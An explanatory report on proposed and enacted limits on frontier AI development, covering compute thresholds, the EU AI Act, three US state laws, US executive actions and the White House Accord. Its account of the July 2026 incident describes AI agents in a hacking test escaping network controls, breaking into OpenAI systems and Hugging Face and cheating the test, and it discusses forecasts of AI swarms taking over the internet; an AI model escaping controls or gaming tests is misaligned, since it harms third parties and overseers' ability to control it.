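# Binding limits on frontier AI development: the competing proposals and how they fit together

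## What counts as a limit on frontier AI development

A binding limit on frontier AI development is a legal rule that forbids, caps, slows or licenses the making of the most capable AI models. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators in the European Union and several US states have already passed rules for the companies that build them. Campaigners, researchers and some of those companies have proposed much stricter rules, up to a treaty that would halt large training runs. Most of the proposals aim to prevent the same few disasters, such as people losing control of an AI system, but they differ in which stage of development they regulate and what they require of companies.

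### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run the data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to correct its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

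The company can then release the model to customers or use it in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. In-house versions often lack the training that makes a public chatbot refuse harmful requests, and they may have permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to start new training runs. Companies often deploy the same model both ways, starting in-house. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used internally before releasing them.

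A rule can apply at any of these points. Before pretraining, a government can require notice of a planned run, cap its size or forbid it. After post-training, it can require tests of the model. During internal deployment, it can send in inspectors or impose a waiting period before the company uses the model to build a better one. At release, it can require a licence or a published safety plan.

Release is the easiest point to police because it is public, and lawmakers have mostly focused on it. Kwon and Casper trace this focus to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that the danger begins when a product reaches the market. They contrast it with nuclear power, where US federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before they test anything. Of the four EU and US frameworks they examined, three cover internal use in some form, but under all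 four a regulator would struggle to find out independently which internal systems exist. What a company does with its best model internally also partly determines what it can release later, and how soon.

A rule that starts at release lets a company train any model and use it internally. Starting the rule at pretraining covers everything that follows, but the regulator then has to apply it before anyone knows what the model can do. Training compute can serve as a proxy for capability at that stage.

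### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations that a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. (10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion of them.) It is a total, and people often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is a number of operations per second. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

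training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need roughly 10,000 of these chips running at top speed for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. In practice, chips run below their top speed, so the developer would need more.

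Regulators use training compute because it tracks capability fairly well and because they can get the number early. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which models trained with more compute make better predictions, and better predictions tend to go with greater capability. A company can estimate the figure before training begins, and the cloud provider that rents out the chips can check it without seeing any trade secrets. A developer who trims a run to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which greatly reduces the incentive to cheat. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler accept that tests of a model's actual capabilities would measure risk better, but those tests can't be run until the model exists.

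President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its undated summary is for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the EU threshold. Newer models may well have used more.

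People disagree about which compute should count towards a limit. Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The recitals of the EU AI Act instead suggest counting the compute used for everything done to improve the model before deployment. Heim and Koessler's argument is weaker now, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while it runs have both grown in relative importance. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the thresholds in current regimes entirely leave out the compute a model uses while it runs.

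Heim and Koessler also wanted to use the compute threshold only as a first filter. A training run above the threshold gets a closer look, and what the regulator finds decides which precautions the company must take. A compute cap, meaning a legal maximum on the training compute of any one model, skips the closer look and makes the threshold itself the limit, so it relies much more on a rough proxy. Heim and Koessler do allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators can remove them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

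### Four questions to ask of any limit

A limit is binding if someone other than the company can punish a breach, whereas a voluntary limit lasts only as long as the company wants it to. A measure can start as voluntary and become binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, but it would become binding if legislators made such access a legal requirement.

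Limits also divide into prohibitions and conditions. Bans, caps and pauses are prohibitions, because they require a company to stop at some point however careful it has been. Licences, audits and waiting periods let a company proceed once it has met their requirements. Amodei's plan sets conditions. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it. The boundary is blurry, because a licence that no applicant could obtain would have the same effect as a ban.

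Labels such as "pause" or "moratorium" are therefore a poor guide to what a proposal would do. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five US proposals by asking of each why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. For limits on development the "why" varies less than the machinery does, so a slightly different set of questions is more useful:

- What sets the limit off? It could be an amount of compute, a capability, a company's revenue or a date.
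- What does it forbid or require?
- Who can lift it, and on what grounds?
- Who enforces it, and with what penalties?

People tend to overlook the question of who can lift a limit. A ban is weak if one official can waive it, and a cap that nobody has the power to raise may stay in force long after the reason for it has gone.

### From the 2023 pause letter to 2026

The best-known early call for a limit is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its 31,810 signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months.

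The letter answers the four questions incompletely. The trigger was a comparison with one company's product, and the signatories gave no way to measure "more powerful". The requirement was clear enough. They set a minimum length for the pause but named nobody who could end or extend it. For enforcement, they relied on the labs to stop publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. An open letter doesn't need the detail of a statute, and this one also listed longer-term measures (dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm) that later proposals have filled in.

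The labs kept training, and although the 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act attached duties to large models, they stopped none. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a bigger demand in its Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. This time the signatories specified what would lift the ban, but not who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

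In 2026 the companies themselves began to ask for something similar. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to openly call for a mechanism that would let labs around the world pause together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that AI may be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

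In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models running as agents, meaning that each could use tools and take many steps towards a goal by itself. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Much of this was an attempt to cheat on the test by finding the answers, and a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. An independent investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as the Washington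 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and said that customer data was unaffected. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents that summer.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei acknowledges. He fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, a forecast the incident cannot confirm. The incident is more useful for deciding when rules should start to apply. The trouble came from an unreleased model during internal testing, so a rule that begins at release would not have covered it.

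A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories said that competition keeps any one lab from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. The competition problem is real, but companies that expect to be held back also have an interest in seeing their rivals held back equally, so the details of what they propose deserve close attention.

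The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause proposed that labs use the time to write shared safety protocols. Amodei thinks the pause would have made little sense, because nobody had a good answer to what the labs would do with the extra time. The models of 2023, he argues, were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous model might behave, whereas current models can teach them a great deal. If he is right, a year or two of delay is worth far more now than six months would have been then.

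Some legislators who had already written binding rules reached a similar view. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the labs to work together to pace development. They wrote that coordinated efforts like this were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

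## Laws in force in the European Union and US states

The state lawmakers who urged the labs to pace themselves in September could not require it. The laws they had written don't let officials stop a company from training a model because it might be dangerous, and the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly give officials that power either. These laws require companies to assess their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. In the EU, the regulator can also take a model off the market. A few clauses apply during development, though most are weaker than they look.

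### The EU AI Act

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The duties come in two tiers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the lower tier at 10^23 FLOP. Above that, a company owes technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes systemic risk, it must also:

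- evaluate the model
- assess and mitigate its risks
- report serious incidents
- protect it against cyberattack

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can designate a smaller model as upper-tier, so developers can't count on avoiding that tier's duties by training more efficiently.

The Act doesn't define a good evaluation or adequate mitigation. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on risk mitigation, replied that they should not "grade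 their own homework". The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry to use these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that in one important way "nothing changes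 in August", and describes "technical compliance dialogues", meaning talks with the companies, as officials' first tool of choice.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The preamble to the amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restates that the Commission alone supervises these models. The regulation also removes the Commission's power to formally approve codes of practice by a separate legal act, on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect". Companies can still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate.

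One duty does start during development. A company must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Commission might conceivably require risk mitigation for a model still in training, but its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns the market. There would be nothing to recall if the company had never released the model, and a company that had released it could pull it from Europe and still use it to build the next one.

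### Three state laws on one template

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating an amendment, which became law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so California's is the only one of the three now in force.

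All three state laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These thresholds cover a much smaller group than the EU's. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the state threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes practically every major developer.

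A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, and how it secures the model's weights. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The company must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

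The laws differ mainly in deadlines, fines and checks. The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois fines come from the engrossed bill, the version that passed the first chamber.

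| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (framework and audits: 1 January 2028) |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
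| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The duty to follow the framework makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable. If a company writes that it will stop training when a model passes some danger threshold and then continues, the state attorney general can sue. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it. It need only publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

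The fines are small for companies of this size. For a company at the revenue threshold for the main duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Under the EU Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. All three laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- access to, alteration of or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
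- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July injured nobody and did little damage, so only the last definition could apply. OpenAI could dispute whether getting around network controls was deception, and whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke deception, so it isn't clear that California's law required a report. The EU Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the case much better because it doesn't require an injury. However, the Commission couldn't fine anyone until a few days later.

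### What the Illinois audits add

In California and New York, the authorities mostly depend on companies or whistleblowers to tell them when a company has broken its own framework. Illinois will add another source of information from 2028, when every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check that it has complied with the law's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference between the three laws.

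Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of getting it.

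Cooley (2026) sees a shift here from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. That is an improvement, but the auditor checks only whether the company complies with the law and its own framework. The auditor isn't asked to judge whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe, so a company that follows a weak framework should pass. Auditors can record alarming findings, but they have no power to halt the company's work.

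### Clauses that touch development

Under the New York and Illinois laws, from January no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the state's administrative costs. In form, this is a licence requirement that applies at the development stage. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, not the model's dangers, and the laws list no safety grounds on which an official could reject it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which is trivial next to the cost of building a frontier model. New York's new office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the filing could become more demanding, but turning it into a safety test would require a bolder reading of the law.

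The laws have more substance on internal deployment. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases it. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential summaries could give officials early warning about an unreleased model, but they don't give officials the power to act on it.

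EU law largely regulates disclosure and release rather than development, while the state laws hardly regulate anything beyond disclosure. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the version of the RAISE Act the legislature debated in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text has no such ban. In all three states, a company can release a model that it considers dangerous, provided that it publishes the required documents, tells the truth in them and hasn't promised in its framework to withhold such a model.

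### SB 1047, the bill that went further

California came closer to setting binding limits on development in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, if that compute cost at least $100 million, along with some fine-tuned versions. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill and later wrote SB 53.

Two provisions of SB 1047 went beyond anything in the current laws. The bill would have required developers to shut down a model and its derivatives completely if the model passed certain risk thresholds. It would also have extended oversight to companies that rent out large computing clusters for training runs, giving them "know-your-customer" duties like those of banks. According to CSIS, EU legislators never considered mandatory shutdown or duties on computing providers, and experts told its researchers that even staunch European supporters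 of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Even so, the bill would not have capped the size of a training run or required a licence to begin one.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair objection to compute thresholds in general, but a strange reason to reject SB 1047 given that he later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that narrows its main duties further. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose ways to cover smaller developers, but legislators removed this provision. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but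 can only recommend changes.

The more obvious difference is that SB 53 required less of companies than SB 1047. Industry heavily opposed SB 1047, while a California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

### Why the modest bills passed

CSIS found this pattern well beyond California when its researchers compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. The researchers recorded each framework's measures and the companies, models, risks and harms it covered.

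The laws commonly required developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess risks and take steps to reduce the risks they found. The laws differed much more in scope, and the EU covered more models and more kinds of harm than any of the states. The most demanding bills had failed, and those that became law mostly required what leading companies already did.

Six bills is a small sample, and only one of them had failed. The changes made to individual bills before they became law are better evidence. The RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases, its whistleblower protections and its mandatory outside evaluations. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS suggests that once SB 53 had passed in its milder form, it became a benchmark that led other bills to become more like it. Illinois doesn't fit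 this theory well, because its legislators copied most of the template but kept the audits that the other two states had dropped. Stricter rules can evidently pass, at least when they require checks on whether a company keeps its commitments but leave the choice of commitments to the company.

A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks can't do much better than those frameworks, and existing practice may not be very good. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites ratings by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the top company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. Both groups favour stricter rules, so their grades may be harsh.

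Much still depends on the company developing a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems by itself, only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision. Since August the Commission has been able to request that a company withdraw such a model from the EU market, but officials in California, New York and Illinois still have no equivalent power.

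## US oversight by executive order, export control and voluntary pledge

In June 2026 the US federal government forced a company to take two frontier models off the market, which officials in California, New York and Illinois still cannot do. It used export controls because Congress has never passed a law that licenses AI models. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. By August federal officials had written a framework for reviewing new models, which they kept private, and in September six leading companies signed a safety pledge at the White House.

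### The June executive order

The administration began to change its approach in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Until then the government had relied largely on agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements left out some frontier companies and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

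President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

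- ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft of the order, which Trump had declined to sign, allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

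The order's threshold also counts only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service says that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order sets no penalty for companies that refuse.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

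On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that export controls apply to one of its products. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

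Americans could in theory have kept using both models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the result "tantamount to a blanket ban" and adds that some of the people who built and maintain the models are foreign nationals. The letter went further than the state laws by restricting who could use a model inside the company, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one.

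People still disagree about why the government acted. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some say Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration may have acted out of a grudge, because Anthropic had angered it by insisting on limits on military use of its models, and officials had already tried to label the company a supply-chain risk.

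The ban was short. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

By then OpenAI had a similar problem. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were, while RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the government. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day, and Sam Altman called the change "bad news". OpenAI went along with the request but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared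 OpenAI to release the model broadly.

Both interventions came before the framework for reviewing new models existed. Agencies had until 1 August to design it, but officials were already deciding in June who could use the models.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though he concedes that no single step created one. He made this case in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in October in the legal publication Lawfare. The administration sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and approves the date of its public release. No company has to take part, but every company has seen what happened to Anthropic, so Conner treats the export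 controls as an implicit threat behind each later request.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that dislikes licensing, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. When Trump signed the order, it had warned that the voluntary programme was really involuntary, and it saw the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The best evidence against this reading is Section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement by this order, which invokes no statute that would allow one. Courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one.

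Conner calls the withdrawal of Anthropic's models a stark contradiction of section 3(c). That is true politically, but the two are probably compatible in law. The section's disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, so it didn't need the order. The disclaimer is therefore much less reassuring than it looks. Just Security's argument is also limited, because the department could rely on export-control law in Anthropic's case, and OpenAI had accepted a request, so there was no command for a court to strike down.

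So Conner is largely right about the effect on releases, although "licensing" may imply more procedure than there was. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, and an applicant who is turned down can usually find out why and appeal. In June the government could refuse a release, but it offered very little of that process. Two cases in one month are also too few to show how regularly officials will use that power. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders were unsure which models it covers and even who has access to the framework.

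### Speed against secrecy

The main argument for governing this way is speed. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a letter, whereas the European Commission had to wait a year after its rules for general-purpose models took effect before it could punish a violation. Officials can also move the classified threshold as models improve, while only legislators can change the figure of 10^26 operations in the state laws. Some secrecy about the tests is also sensible, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might give attackers ideas.

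Even critics accept that the government needs some power of this kind. Transformer notes that Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Conner writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

In a Lawfare essay summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made by intervening in particular companies. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* focuses more on where decisions are made, and argues that the question of who may use these models is moving from open politics into national security, where far fewer people can take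 part.

The unpublished framework made this worse. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes complaints from groups that rarely agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. The LessWrong post adds that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance and so can't see how a classified system reviews their work.

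Secret rules are also easy to abuse. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company's model while a rival in which the president's family had invested went ahead. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The suspicion that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic has more support, given their earlier dispute. But a grudge probably isn't the full explanation, because GPT-5.6 was also limited and OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. One company got a 90-minute deadline and the other got a request. That difference could reflect risk or favouritism, and outsiders can't tell which without a published standard.

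Conner would keep the emergency power but limit it. Congress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These checks would cause little delay because they would come after the order.

### The White House Accord

The administration took a gentler approach on 29 September, when Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

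The accord's title is misleading. Trump signed an order the same day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord is therefore about frontier models in general, and it places no limit on building AI that far exceeds human ability.

The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of checks:

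1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
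4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

On paper, the accord is better than the state laws in one way, because it calls for outside checks on whether the safety controls work. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework. The accord also applies during training, so it would cover an unreleased model like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to a series of testing incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

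Nobody can enforce the accord, because it creates no new legal requirements, sets no penalty and gives no official the job of checking that companies comply. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, and the company does not have to publish what they find. Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

News from the same day showed the weakness of relying on internal checks. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, while OpenAI's president was in Washington, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have taken the warnings more seriously, but under the accord the auditor could only have told the board.

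The text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The signatories disagreed in public about how much more was needed. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In the meantime, a company could make the pledge partly enforceable on its own by writing the four layers into the safety framework it must publish in California. The state attorney general could then sue the company for ignoring them.

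### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace requests and pledges with law, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own proposals. The most detailed of the early bills is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives its main terms. The Department of Energy would have to set up a programme within 90 days of enactment to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. The tests would include attempts to break the model's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those of real attackers.

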